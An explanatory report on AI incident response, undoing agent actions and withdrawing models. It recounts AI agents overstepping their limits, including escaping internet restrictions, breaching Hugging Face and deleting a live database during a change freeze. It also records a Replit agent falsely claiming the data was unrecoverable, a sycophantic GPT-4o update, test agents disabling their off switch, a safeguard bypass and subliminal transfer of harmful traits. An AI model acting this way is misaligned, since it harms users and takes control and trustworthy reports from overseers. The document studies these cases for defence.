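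In another incident that summer, OpenAI's agents accessed a portal of Medicare, the US public health insurance programme, on 18 June. OpenAI knew of the access in August and reported it to the government on 10 September, 84 days after it happened. Depending on which day in August it found out, OpenAI took between 10 and 40 days to report what it knew.

The most recent case began on 20 September, when an agent in an OpenAI training run got around restrictions on internet access and queried an outside chatbot. Press Trust of India (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, reported that OpenAI stopped the affected run, and the company then paused other work. OpenAI had described the incident by 25 September, so the response took at most five days, but how long it took to notice, decide and act individually is not public.

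The table uses the earliest dated event in each incident as its start.

| Incident | Start | Detection delay | Decision delay | Correction delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents reach the internet, before the breach | 26 May | Up to 32 days: a team saw signs at about the start, on-call staff knew on 27 June | 8 days | Under a day, but agents were online again by 8 July |
| Hugging Face breach, OpenAI's response | 11 July | 8 days to the alarm, 9 to the link with Hugging Face | Under 6 hours from the alarm to the first stops | 4 days to the reported shutdown, 10 to the last known copy |
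| Hugging Face breach, Hugging Face's response | 11 July | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown; about 2.5 days for all three delays together |
| Anthropic's test incidents | April, day unknown | 12 to 16 weeks for the earliest | Under a day to stop the tests | Tests stopped the same day; repairs at the affected organisations unknown |
| Medicare portal access | 18 June | 6 to 11 weeks | Unknown | Unknown; report to the government after 12 weeks |
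| OpenAI training run | 20 September | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown; at most 5 days for all three delays together |

Detection took up most of the response time in Anthropic's case and nearly all of the time before the first stops in OpenAI's July response. People decided quickly once they believed the problem was serious. In the first row, however, staff had the main facts on 27 June and took another eight days to act, a delay that faster detection would not have shortened.

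How much these delays matter depends on how fast the situation changes in the meantime. If the leading models' time horizon doubles every four months, it grows by only 5% in eight days, and by 60% to 90% in the 12 to 16 weeks that Anthropic needed. The breach moved much faster. According to OpenAI, the agents went from running code in one part of Hugging Face's systems to administrator access across several clusters of machines in under 13 hours. OpenAI's eight-day detection delay was about 15 times as long. Defenders have to respond to an ongoing intrusion within hours or minutes, whatever the pace of AI development.

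### The capacity to review

Detection also depends on how much people can read. Anthropic's search covered 141,006 test runs, of which six contained the break-ins. If staff had instead read a random sample of 1,000 runs, the sample would have had about a 4% chance of including at least one of the six. They would have had to read about 15,400 runs for a 50% chance. At ten minutes per run, one person would have needed about 13 years of full-time work to read all 141,006.

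Anthropic found all three incidents within a day of starting to look. The records had been there since April, so the search accounted for about one day of a detection delay of at least 12 weeks. The rest of the delay passed because nobody had a reason to look until another company had an accident. Hugging Face's investigation was also fast. Its investigators reconstructed some 17,600 actions by the attacking agents, which would have taken one person more than seven working weeks at a minute per action. With AI's help, the company did in hours what it says would usually take days.

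When people do have to check each item, their delay can grow abruptly as the workload approaches what they can handle. Suppose a team can review 100 changes to a company's software per day. If changes arrive at random and review times vary in the usual way assumed by queueing theory, the average change takes

1 / (capacity − arrivals)

days to get through. With 90 arrivals a day, that is a tenth of a day, and with 99 it is a full day. With 110, the backlog grows by ten changes a day for as long as the excess lasts, and after a month a new change waits three days before anyone looks at it.

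Anthropic's eightfold rise in lines of code per engineer, mentioned earlier, would push almost any review team past that point if people still read every line as carefully as before. In practice, a team under such pressure will probably read faster or skip some changes. This keeps the queue short, but reviewers miss more flaws, and those can go undiscovered for much longer than a change ever waited in the queue. Problems that ordinary users can see are easier to catch. Complaints about flattery, for example, led OpenAI to withdraw an update to its GPT-4o model within days in April 2025. Ordinary users don't see internal tests and training runs, so they can't report problems there.

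Outside evaluators are under similar pressure. METR's review of Anthropic's July models came out after 16 weeks, and its investigation of the Hugging Face breach focused on a single week of agents' activity. The Decoder reports that METR now wants independent experts to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents, with the ability to run the models involved and analyse their training data. That would make the findings more trustworthy and help people find root causes. But it would also take time, and the developer may have trained a successor by the end, so stopping the activity can't depend on finishing the investigation.

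### Reporting deadlines

Several jurisdictions now set deadlines for reporting serious AI incidents to a public authority. The EU's deadlines are in its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers can voluntarily follow to show that they comply with the AI Act. California and New York set theirs in state laws, SB 53 and the RAISE Act. The New York law takes effect in January 2027.

| Rules | Deadline for the first report | Event that starts the clock |
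|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | The developer becomes aware of its model's involvement |
| California SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The developer discovers the incident |
| New York RAISE Act | 72 hours | The developer determines that an incident has occurred |

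All of these reporting periods start after detection. A developer can't report what it doesn't know about. If the deadline ran from the start of the problem, it would already have passed for any old incident that a search turned up, so developers would have a reason not to search. The current rules avoid this, but they also set no deadline for a developer that never looks.

Anthropic's case shows that such a deadline covers only a small part of the whole response. The company told the affected organisations three days after finding the incidents. If it had told a regulator at the same time, it would have met even New York's 72-hour deadline, give or take the time of day, although the first break-in had happened at least 12 weeks earlier. In the Hugging Face case, a clock that starts when the model's involvement is known would have started on 20 July, nine days after the breach began. The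 warnings in May and June would not have started it, because nobody had yet connected them to harm outside the company.

Many incidents may fall outside the rules. California's definition mostly requires death, injury or the materialisation of a catastrophic risk, though it also covers some cases in which a model deceives its developer to escape control. A break-in that exposes data but hurts nobody may not qualify. If a law like New York's had applied to the Medicare access, OpenAI would have missed the deadline even on the most favourable reading, because it took at least ten days to tell the government after finding out.

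Reporting deadlines can still shorten responses indirectly, because an authority that receives a report within days can warn other developers, as OpenAI's public disclosure in effect warned Anthropic. The EU code's shorter limits for infrastructure and cyberattacks make sense for this purpose, since the same weakness may be exploitable elsewhere.

### Incidents that nobody has found

The delays in the table come only from detected incidents, and the longer an incident takes to detect, the more likely it is to be missing when someone compiles the figures. Suppose half of all incidents are detected after a week and the other half after a year. A researcher who compiles the figures three months after the incidents began will find only the first half and report an average delay of one week, when the true average is about six months. Epidemiologists faced this bias when they estimated the incubation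 period of AIDS from people who had already fallen ill.

There are signs that some incidents go unnoticed or undisclosed. Two of the organisations that Anthropic's models broke into had not noticed, and presumably would have remained unaware. In September, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI’s rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses*, the independent researcher Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller found evidence that OpenAI's agents had hijacked two Hugging Face accounts and probed the company's servers as early as 13 May. OpenAI replied that it had already disclosed the 13 May event, but researchers told Reuters that the probing appeared to go beyond what OpenAI's August report described. OpenAI has acknowledged some other incidents only after third parties made them public.

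A second, opposite bias is that published chronologies favour incidents that lasted long enough to do damage, because nobody writes a technical report about a misbehaving agent that an engineer stops within a minute. The Decoder reports that METR has documented 44 incidents of misbehaviour by the big developers' agents, including escapes from tests, invented results and actions that users did not want. The systematic records METR asks for would include more incidents that were caught quickly. They would still omit incidents that nobody noticed, which matters because the longest delays raise the average and the overshoot most.

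Companies can partly get around this by planting faults. If a company secretly stages a harmless break-out from a test environment, it knows exactly when the problem began, so it can time how long its staff take to notice and record when they never do. OpenAI says it is adding automated probes that regularly test whether its security controls work. Such drills measure the delay only for the kinds of failure their designers think of, and before May 2026 few people would have thought to plant a message board run by agents on a package server.

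## Undoing what an AI agent has done

In the incidents of 2026, days or weeks often passed before anyone stopped the agents responsible. Such a delay matters less if people can undo what the agent did in the meantime. An agent acts through tool calls, which are the model's requests for another program to edit a file, change a database or send a message.

A single action counts as reversible if someone can restore the earlier state within a stated cost and time. These limits depend on the use. An hour without its database may be tolerable for an online shop but not for an ambulance dispatcher.

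### Undo, compensation and neither

Restoring a file from a saved copy is a true undo. Refunding a mistaken payment only compensates the customer, who may have missed a rent payment before the money came back. Some actions allow neither. After a leak, a company can replace passwords but can't make people forget medical records they have read.

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) gives three conditions that must hold to restore an earlier state exactly: someone has a full record of that state, the person or agent undoing the action can write it back without anyone else's help, and no outsider has seen, received or acted on the change.

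They sorted 536 tools that agents can call into five classes, from R0 for tools that only read to R4 for disclosures and anything unrecognised. Of the 203 tools that do more than read, they put 115 (57%) in R4. These labels are drafts and hard to agree on. When Sufi reviewed a sample with an AI assistant's help, his ratings matched the draft labels for only 75 of 148 tools and were stricter for 67. Some of the disagreement was about who might have seen a change and who could reverse it.

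An action can also break a rule in a way that a technical undo can't repair. *No Task Fails Every Time* (2026) gives the example of an agent that changes a record without the required approval. The record is easy to restore, but the agent still acted without approval.

### How reversible steps add up to an irreversible result

Suppose an agent deletes a backup. This is reversible, because someone can make a new copy from the original. Deleting the original is also reversible as long as the backup exists. If the agent does both, the data is gone, even though a reviewer who judged each step by itself would have approved both.

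Information can leak in the same way. Reading a private file and opening a web page each change nothing, but an agent that reads the file and then includes its contents in the web address it requests has sent them to the site's owner. Waghmare and Sufi therefore treat any call that could send data out as R4 once the agent has read data, unless the call goes to an approved destination. They applied this rule to recorded test runs in which attackers had tried to hijack an agent. The rule flagged the responsible action in all 29 runs where they could link a successful attack to a particular action. A simpler rule that flagged only write actions caught 18. It missed the other 11, which the full rule caught only because it treats web visits as possible leaks.

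*Designing for Doubt* (2026) points out that an early mistake can also limit what later corrections achieve. If an agent emails customers the wrong price, some may order before it corrects the price list. Longer runs are more likely to include a step that can't be undone. If each action has an independent 99.9% chance of being reversible, a run of 1,000 actions has only a 37% chance of being fully reversible.

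### Teaching machines to estimate reversibility

Before language models could use tools, researchers tried to make simpler agents avoid irreversible actions. These agents were trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and comes to favour those that earn a reward. Such an agent will break a vase in its path if nobody has set a penalty for doing so.

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, proposed a general penalty for closing off options. They defined the reachability R(x; y) of state y from state x as the highest expected value of γ^N that any way of acting can achieve, where N is the number of steps from x to y and γ is a discount factor of at most 1. With γ = 1, this is the best possible chance of ever reaching y. The penalty compares the agent's current state c with a baseline state b and averages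 the lost reachability over all n possible states s:

d = (1/n) × Σ max(R(b; s) − R(c; s), 0)

The agent then maximises its task reward minus β × d. β sets how much reward justifies a given loss of options, so an agent asked to make an omelette will still break eggs.

For example, if a room contains vases that can be broken but not repaired, and γ = 1, breaking one vase puts half of all states out of reach, so d is 0.5. Breaking two gives 0.75. An older penalty, which measured only whether the agent could get back to the baseline, reaches its maximum after one vase, so it gives the agent no reason to spare the second. But relative reachability also levels off, since d is 0.999 after ten vases and barely higher after a hundred. Krakovna and colleagues suggested giving more weight to the states that people value.

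The choice of baseline turned out to matter a great deal. They tested the penalties in small grid-based simulations:

- With the starting state as the baseline, agents in a sushi restaurant took a dish off the conveyor belt, because a customer was about to eat it and eating is irreversible.
- With a world in which the agent had never acted as the baseline, agents rescued a vase from a conveyor belt, collected the reward and put the vase back to be smashed. This happened when the penalty also counted delays in reaching a state.
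- With the state that would have followed if the agent had skipped only its latest action, relative reachability avoided both mistakes.

Relative reachability also kept agents from pushing a box into a corner from which they couldn't retrieve it. The older penalty failed this test with every baseline.

When the relative reachability penalty was measured against a baseline in which the agent never acted, it led agents to disable their own off switch. This happened because the penalty covers lost options but not gained ones, and an agent that stays on has more options. A version that penalised every difference from the baseline prevented this, but also discouraged desirable changes.

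The exact method doesn't scale beyond such small worlds because it compares every pair of states and needs a simulator to work out the baseline. A system of 20 on-off switches has about a million states and a trillion pairs. Doing nothing can also be a poor baseline. In a car on a winding road, doing nothing leads to a crash, so the agent would get no penalty for spilling coffee on the seats.

*There Is No Turning Back* (Grinsztajn, Ferret and colleagues, 2021) presents a way to learn reversibility from experience. It defines an action's degree of reversibility within K steps as the highest probability, over all ways of acting afterwards, of returning to the original state within those K steps. Because that is hard to calculate, the researchers trained a neural network on the easier problem of predicting which of two shuffled observations from the same run came first. If an agent keeps opening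 and closing a door, the network's predictions are no better than chance. A broken glass nearly always comes after an intact one, so the network predicts the order with high confidence, and the method treats the change as irreversible.

Google Research's *Self-Supervised Reversibility-Aware Reinforcement Learning* describes agents trained with an estimate of how reversible each action is. The estimate is used either to penalise hard-to-reverse actions or to block them and make the agent choose again. In simple tasks, the agents learned never to fail and to cause no side effects, even without seeing the task's reward. Google Research also reports better results on Sokoban, a puzzle in which a badly pushed box can get stuck permanently.

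This method can misclassify a reversible action as irreversible because of an agent's habits. If an agent always visits the kitchen before the garden, the network may infer that nobody can go back to the kitchen. Grinsztajn and colleagues reduced this problem by using agents that keep varying their behaviour, but actions that take many steps to undo are still hard to recognise as reversible. If an agent chooses every available action at least 10% of the time, the theory guarantees only that an action reversible in five steps scores at least 0.000005, while an irreversible action scores zero. *Learning to Undo* (2025) also criticised the method's fixed time window and single threshold, and replaced them with a running estimate of reversibility and an explicit rollback operation.

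Both methods can only compare the states they observe, a further weakness that matters more for today's agents. If an agent posts a secret and deletes it a minute later, the website looks the same as before, and neither method will detect a loss unless the state includes what readers now know.

### Building an undo around the agent

Developers of language-model agents mostly rely on the systems around the agent to make its actions reversible. An incident in July 2025 shows what these systems can do. Jason Lemkin, founder of the software-business community SaaStr, was testing the coding agent of Replit, a platform on which people build apps by describing them. According to Fortune (2025), the agent deleted a live database with records of more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies during a freeze that was supposed to prevent any changes.

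The agent then told Lemkin that he couldn't restore the data. In posts reproduced by LatestLY, he repeated its claim that it had destroyed every version of the database, then reported that the rollback had worked. Replit had already documented that a rollback would cover database changes, as The Stack pointed out. Replit later attributed the agent's claim to hallucination, according to SFist (2025). The deletion was reversible, but Lemkin might have lost the data if he had believed the agent. Replit's rollback discards everything done after the saved checkpoint, so he would have lost more work if he had rolled back later.

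The checkpoint was a *snapshot*, a copy of a system's state that people can return to. Restoring a snapshot can destroy other people's work. Waghmare and Sufi tested what happens when someone edits a file after an agent has changed it. Restoring the whole file erased the later edit. Merging the versions preserved the later edit when the two edits were in separate paragraphs, but when they overlapped, the merge had to wait until someone resolved the conflict.

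*Revisable by Design* (2026) notes that a developer can always cut an agent's working context back to an earlier point, but that only some of the agent's effects on the world are reversible. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026) gives agents a tool that returns them to an earlier state with a note on what went wrong, to make them less likely to repeat the mistake. Long-term memory is harder to repair, because if an agent has acted on a false memory, someone has to find every decision that relied on it. A survey, *Always-On Agents* (2026), found that very few such agents keep the records needed to do this.

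With *staged changes*, the agent works on a copy, and its changes reach the live system only after a person or an automatic test has checked them. After the incident, Replit began separating development databases from live ones automatically. If they had been separated earlier, Lemkin's agent would have deleted test data instead of live data.

*Delayed commitment* puts a wait between an order and its effect. An email can sit in an outbox for ten minutes, and deleted files can stay in a bin for 30 days. This reversal window helps only if it is longer than the response time. OpenAI took eight days to raise an alarm after the Hugging Face breach began, so a bin that emptied after seven days would have lost any files deleted at the start. Long waits cause few problems for deletions but are often unacceptable for messages and payments.

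*Limited permissions* prevent an action instead of reversing it. Lemkin's freeze failed because the agent still had the access it needed to delete the database. Read-only access would have enforced the freeze whatever the agent decided. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes an intermediate setting that lets an agent read and write files but not delete them. The agent might still destroy a file's contents by overwriting them, so this setting works best with snapshots.

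*Compensating transactions* are for steps that can't be undone by simply restoring an earlier state. Database researchers described the idea in 1987 under the name "saga". Each step of a long task gets a matching step that offsets it, and if the task fails, the system runs the offsetting steps in reverse order. An agent that has booked a flight and then a hotel but can't get a visa would cancel the hotel and then the flight. *POLAR* (2026) describes two recent versions for language-model agents. In SagaLLM, a model writes the offsetting steps while planning the task, and in STRATUS, a separate undo agent works back through a list of executed actions. POLAR itself looks for a reversing sequence before an action runs, and blocks the action if its reversibility score is too low. The tested version didn't simulate the state the action would leave, so a sequence that looks valid beforehand could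 still fail.

*Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) logs every tool call and looks up an offsetting action for each, but if it finds none, it treats the tool as having had no side effects. That default is dangerous because disclosures and other irreversible actions have no offsetting action. Waghmare and Sufi's classifier instead treats an unknown tool as irreversible. *Task-State Governance* (2026) is similarly careful and shows users, before a rollback, which effects will remain.

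Compensation is also harder when several agents work at once, a problem that *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) leaves open. If one agent adds stock to an inventory record by mistake and another sells it, correcting the record still leaves customers waiting for goods that don't exist.

### How many actions are irreversible?

The best available measurement of how often AI agents take irreversible actions comes from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). Anthropic randomly sampled 998,481 tool calls that customers' agents had made through its public API and had Claude classify each one from its context. About 0.8% appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer.

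That is about 8,000 irreversible actions in every million. If they were spread evenly, an agent that took 100 actions on a task would have a 55% chance of taking at least one irreversible action. They probably cluster in certain kinds of work, so fewer tasks would contain any and some would contain many.

The figure is rough. Privacy rules kept Anthropic's staff from inspecting the underlying data, though they checked the classifications against internal data where they could. Claude judged each call separately, so it would miss combinations like the deleted backup and original. On the other hand, it couldn't tell real actions from simulated ones, so some of the 8,000 may have had no effect on anyone. Nearly half the calls came from software engineering, where agents make many small file edits, and the share could be quite different in sales or finance.

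Waghmare and Sufi's much higher figures don't contradict this, because they counted tools, while Anthropic counted tool uses. An agent may, for example, read a hundred files for every message it sends.

Irreversible actions are hard to detect automatically because they are rare. Suppose about 8,000 in a million actions are irreversible, and a classifier catches 95% of them but wrongly flags 5% of the rest. It would flag about 7,600 irreversible actions and 49,600 others, so about seven out of eight warnings would be false. It would also miss about 400 irreversible actions.

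### The trouble with asking for approval

One safeguard is to have a person approve every irreversible action. The main objection is that reviewers who get too many requests stop reading them. According to Anthropic, users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approved about 93% of permission requests and paid less attention as they saw more of them. The approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, since most requests may have deserved approval. A better test would be to plant harmful requests and count how many of them users approve.

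Those requests covered all kinds of file changes, commands and network access, and most of these actions were probably reversible. Anthropic cut the number of requests by 84% when it confined the agent to a sandbox, an enclosed environment where it could edit files freely but had no network access by default. If only 0.8% of actions needed approval, a user would see one request per 125 actions, which seems manageable.

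A cautious definition of "irreversible" could bring the problem back, though. Waghmare and Sufi's system also requires approval for actions that can't be undone, only compensated for. In 1,209 recorded runs without an attack, it would have requested approval for 1,904 of 8,761 calls (22%). Requiring approval for every writing action would have produced 1,895 requests, so classifying actions by reversibility did not reduce the number. Saving copies of files beforehand would have removed just one request. These figures come from replays of benchmark tests with an older model and no human reviewers, so they don't show how well people would have judged the requests.

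Anthropic argues against rules that require approval of every action, and prefers that people monitor agents and step in when necessary. Experienced Claude Code users do work this way. They let the agent run without approvals in over 40% of sessions, compared with about 20% for new users, but they also interrupt it more often, in 9% of turns compared with 5%. This is a sensible way to supervise reversible work, but it does little for irreversible actions, which may be over before anyone can interrupt. Anthropic sells these agents and benefits when they need less supervision, but its argument doesn't rule out requiring approval only for irreversible actions.

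Software can take over some of the reviewing. In Claude Code's auto mode, a classifier replaces the human approver. A fast filter checks each action before it runs, and a slower check follows only if the filter flags something. The coding editor Cursor has a similar classifier, which explains a blocked action to the agent instead of sending the user another request. Anthropic says auto mode stops roughly 83% of actions in which the agent oversteps its task. About one in six gets through, which is tolerable if someone can undo the action later.

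People's attention is best spent on irreversible actions that could do serious harm. A thank-you note sent to a customer is irreversible too, but nobody needs to approve it. If one person spent a minute reviewing each of the 8,000 irreversible actions in a million, it would take 133 hours. If only a tenth of them could do serious harm, the reviewer could spend ten minutes on each of those in the same time.

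## Taking back a model, a release or a dependence

If a model deletes a database because of a fault in the model, restoring the database leaves that fault in place, so the developer also has to take back the model. This gets harder the further the model has spread. During training it exists only on the developer's computers, but once published it may run on thousands of machines the developer doesn't know about.

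The table runs roughly from the easiest thing to take back to the hardest. The times are rough estimates.

| What to take back | What that requires | What closes the reversal window | How quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| A training run | A saved earlier version | Staff delete the earlier version, or the model acts on outside systems | Hours to weeks |
| An internal model | A record of every copy and of everything built with it | Its code and data enter other systems and later models | Weeks to months |
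| A public model on the developer's servers | A previous version that is ready to run | Users come to rely on it | Months |
| Published weights | Every copy | Someone downloads them | Minutes to hours |
| A published method | Everyone who understood it forgets it | A capable researcher reads it | Hours to days |
| Reliance on AI | People who can do the work without it | Skills fade, staff leave and the workload outgrows them | Months to years |

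### Stopping a run and withdrawing an internal model

Developers regularly save copies of a model's weights, known as checkpoints, during training, so they can stop a run to investigate a suspected problem, then either continue or go back to a checkpoint from before it began. The main cost is idle chips. At $2 per chip per hour, pausing a run on 20,000 chips wastes about $1 million a day, enough to make managers hesitate over an ambiguous alarm.

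Staff can't roll a model back if they have deleted the old checkpoints to save space and every remaining one has the flaw. Deleting a model also can't undo what it did with tools during training. In September 2026, for example, an OpenAI agent queried an outside chatbot in the middle of a training run.

An internal model is harder to withdraw because colleagues are already using it. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI's staff needed six more days to find and shut down a version they had missed. A developer can complete such a search only if it knows where every copy is running. Meanwhile, code the model writes goes into the company's software, and its text goes into training data. This can start in the first week, but it usually takes longer for so much to depend on the output that replacing it is impractical.

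### Rolling back GPT-4o in April 2025

A public model that runs on the developer's own servers is technically easy to withdraw, because every request passes through those servers. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes one such withdrawal day by day. On Thursday 24 April 2025, the company began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and finished the next day. The updated model flattered users, reinforced their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

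By Sunday 27 April, the problem was clear to OpenAI's staff. Late that night they changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation, to limit the damage. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said on 29 April that free users had the old version back and paying users would get it later that day.

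The response time was about five days, including three for detection. It could have been shorter, because some expert testers had said before the release that the model felt slightly off. But OpenAI had no release test for flattery and gave more weight to a trial in which users seemed to like the update. OpenAI also believes the problem may have come from a combination of changes that had each looked beneficial, including a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A reviewer who approved each change separately could have missed their combined effect.

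The rollback restored the old model but did not undo what people had already done on the updated model's advice. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and the update may have encouraged a few of them to quit a job or stop taking a medicine.

### The withdrawal that users reversed

On 7 August 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT's menu. Many users objected, some because the change disrupted their work and others because they had grown attached to the older model's manner. Altman promised within about a day to restore GPT-4o for paying subscribers, and it was back in their menus within a week.

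In both April and August, OpenAI made the same technical change, replacing one model on its servers with another. But in April it replaced a version that was a few days old with one people already knew, while in August it removed a model that had been in ChatGPT for 15 months. OpenAI finally retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, after giving two weeks' notice and reporting that only 0.1% of users still chose it on a given day. Some users still protested, but far fewer people were using the model by then.

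OpenAI did not withdraw the model in August for safety reasons, so it had little reason to hold out against its customers. A company that believed a model was dangerous might have refused to bring it back, but it would still have faced the same objections. People also have an extra reason to oppose the removal of a model that flatters them, even though the flattery may be what needs correcting.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

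The US government forced the next prominent withdrawal. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, together with Claude Mythos 5, a version of the same model for selected cyber defenders, with fewer safeguards. On 12 June, the government imposed export controls that required Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

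The government acted after learning of a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. With their prompts, the model identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code demonstrating how to exploit one of them. Anthropic replied that weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities and that every model it tested could write the same demonstration. The company had an obvious interest in this conclusion, but it also reports that researchers at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and considered them extraordinarily strong.

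Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but it also flags more harmless requests. Some US organisations regained access to Mythos 5 after the government approved this on 26 June. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July, 19 days after its suspension.

Switching the model off was quick. Examining the report, building the classifier and reaching agreement took up nearly all of the 19 days. Fable 5 was only three days old when it was suspended, so few customers can have reorganised their work around it. A suspension a year later would have been just as easy technically but much more disruptive. The order was aimed at foreign nationals but cut off Americans as well. It worked on every user at once, which would have been impossible if Anthropic had published the model's weights on 9 June.

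### How a flaw can outlast its model

Withdrawing a model leaves its output in place. If a flawed model wrote 5% of a company's software before anyone noticed, that code keeps running after the model is withdrawn, and someone has to find and check it. A later model can also learn the flaw, as happened when OpenAI trained a model while its agents had a forbidden route to the internet.

Developers often train one model on text that another has written, and the obvious precaution is to filter the text for signs of a known flaw. In 2025, Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues found that a trait can pass through such a filter, an effect they called subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the design:

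1. The experimenters instruct a "teacher" model to love cats, for example, and have it continue lists of three-digit numbers.
2. They discard every reply that contains anything except numbers and separators.
3. They train a "student" model on the remaining lists, without the instruction about cats.
4. They ask the student for its favourite animal and compare its answers with those it gave before training.

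Student models named the teacher model's favorite animal more often, although they had seen only numbers from the teacher. More harmful traits also passed through numbers, code and written reasoning. However, the effect was reliable only in OpenAI's models and inconsistent in open-weight ones. The 2025 experiments also found no transfer between models that had started training from different random weights.

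Nief and colleagues consider the effect fragile. They mostly used LoRA, which saves computing resources by leaving a model's original weights unchanged and training a small set of added numbers. The effect was strongest when this set was medium-sized, and it vanished when they adjusted all the weights. It also depended on the system prompt. In one test, a student named wolves in 50% of its answers with the system prompt used in training and in 13% with no system prompt, compared with 9% for the untrained model.

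*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) disagrees on two important points. It reports transfer when all of a model's weights are adjusted, and also between models with different starting weights, training data, sizes and designs, though transfer between different models was usually much weaker. When teacher and student came from the same model, 97% of students developed a stronger preference than any student in the comparison group, and the typical increase among them was 35 percentage points. When starting weights and the order of the training data both differed, only 19% did, and the typical increase was 0.8 points.

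Most of these models were very small, and the strongest transfer between different models often required so much training that the students got worse at ordinary language. But a developer's next model may well share its predecessor's starting weights, and the studies agree that transfer can be strong in that case. Tang and colleagues also found that teachers with equally strong preferences could pass them on to very different degrees, depending on how the teachers' own training documents expressed the preference. The measured strength of a flaw in one model is therefore a poor guide to how much of it a successor will inherit.

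Preferences for animals are harmless, but in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) ran similar tests with teachers they had trained to give harmful advice. On average, these teachers gave coherent but harmful answers to 83% of test questions, compared with 7% for the original model. Students trained on the teachers' harmless answers, which another model had filtered, gave harmful answers to 58%. The figure was 26% when the answers used for training were solutions to mathematics problems.

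In another version, the student wrote all the text and the teacher only rated how likely the teacher itself would have been to choose each word. Harmful answers still rose to 67%. When the researchers filtered out 15% to 20% of the student's text during this kind of training, the student gave harmful answers about as often as without the filter. Removing harmful text from the training data is therefore not enough to prevent harmful answers.

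The inherited flaw was reversible. When Askin and colleagues trained flawed students with an aligned teacher, harmful answers fell to nearly their original level with each of the three training methods. They suggest that the models' earlier safety training may have made it easier to restore good behaviour than to spread bad behaviour. They worked with models of modest size and knew which ones they had corrupted. To do the same, a developer needs to discover the flaw, know which models descend from the flawed one and still have a clean model to use as the teacher. It therefore makes sense to keep old models and records of what each one helped to train.

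### Why nobody can recall published weights

A model's weights are an ordinary file, so once someone finishes downloading them, the publisher no longer controls the only copy. A model with 8 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 16 gigabytes, which a fast home connection of one gigabit per second can download in about two minutes. A model with a trillion weights takes up two terabytes and needs about four and a half hours.

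The publisher can delete its own copy of the model, ask websites to remove theirs and withdraw the licence, but only people who respect the licence will comply. Others can run the model on their own machines without contacting the publisher. They can also retrain it to remove its refusals, so a safeguard the publisher built in may not last.

In February 2023, Meta offered its language model LLaMA only to approved researchers. About a week later, somebody posted the weights on a public forum. Meta sent removal requests to sites that helped people get the files, but copies kept circulating. Meta published the model's successor openly that July.

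Stolen weights are just as hard to recall, and the developer may not know about the theft. A thief may prefer to keep the weights private, which limits the number of users, but nobody can verify a thief's promise to delete them. If the theft takes four hours and the developer needs a week to notice it, even a good response will come too late to stop it.

The harm from a particular set of published weights may still decline. The largest models need expensive hardware, so most people who have the weights can't run them, and defenders can fix the weaknesses that an old model can find. Neither undoes the release, but both mean that the danger need not be permanent.

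Publishing a model's weights also protects users from losing access if the developer withdraws it. Nobody could have taken away the open-weight model that Hugging Face's investigators fell back on in July 2026. People who liked GPT-4o would not have had to petition OpenAI if they had owned a copy. Irreversibility preserves a model's benefits as well as its harms, so the case against publishing a model depends on how much harm it could do.

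### Taking back a method

A method is even harder to recall than a file, because people can remember it and write it down again. The reversal window closes as soon as a capable researcher understands the method. Keeping a method secret may also delay others only briefly, because knowing that something works can be enough to make them look for it. OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024 without explaining in detail how it had trained it. Four months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable model, R1, and published its method.

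Knowledge can nevertheless decay. *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (MacKenzie and Spinardi, 1995) argues that bomb designers rely on judgement they acquire through practice, so a long halt in design and testing could partly "uninvent" the bomb. The United States later spent years relearning how to make Fogbank, a secret material in some of its warheads, because it had kept few records and most of the people who knew the process had left.

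Losing know-how through disuse is a weak hope for AI. Warhead designers work in a few secret laboratories, and testing a bomb is hard to hide, but many AI methods come with working code that a newcomer can run. Some AI skills, such as managing a training run on tens of thousands of chips, are more like bomb design and could fade if everyone stopped practising them. That would take years, and every developer would have to agree to stop.

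### Losing the ability to work without AI

Here, an organisation depends on AI when it can no longer stop using it without unacceptable disruption or expense. This can be true even while the AI works well, but it becomes a problem when a fault, an attack or a government order makes the AI unavailable.

The best-known evidence of lost skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Some clinics use AI that marks suspicious spots on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) compared how often doctors at four Polish centres found adenomas when working without AI, in the three months before the centres introduced it and in the three months after.

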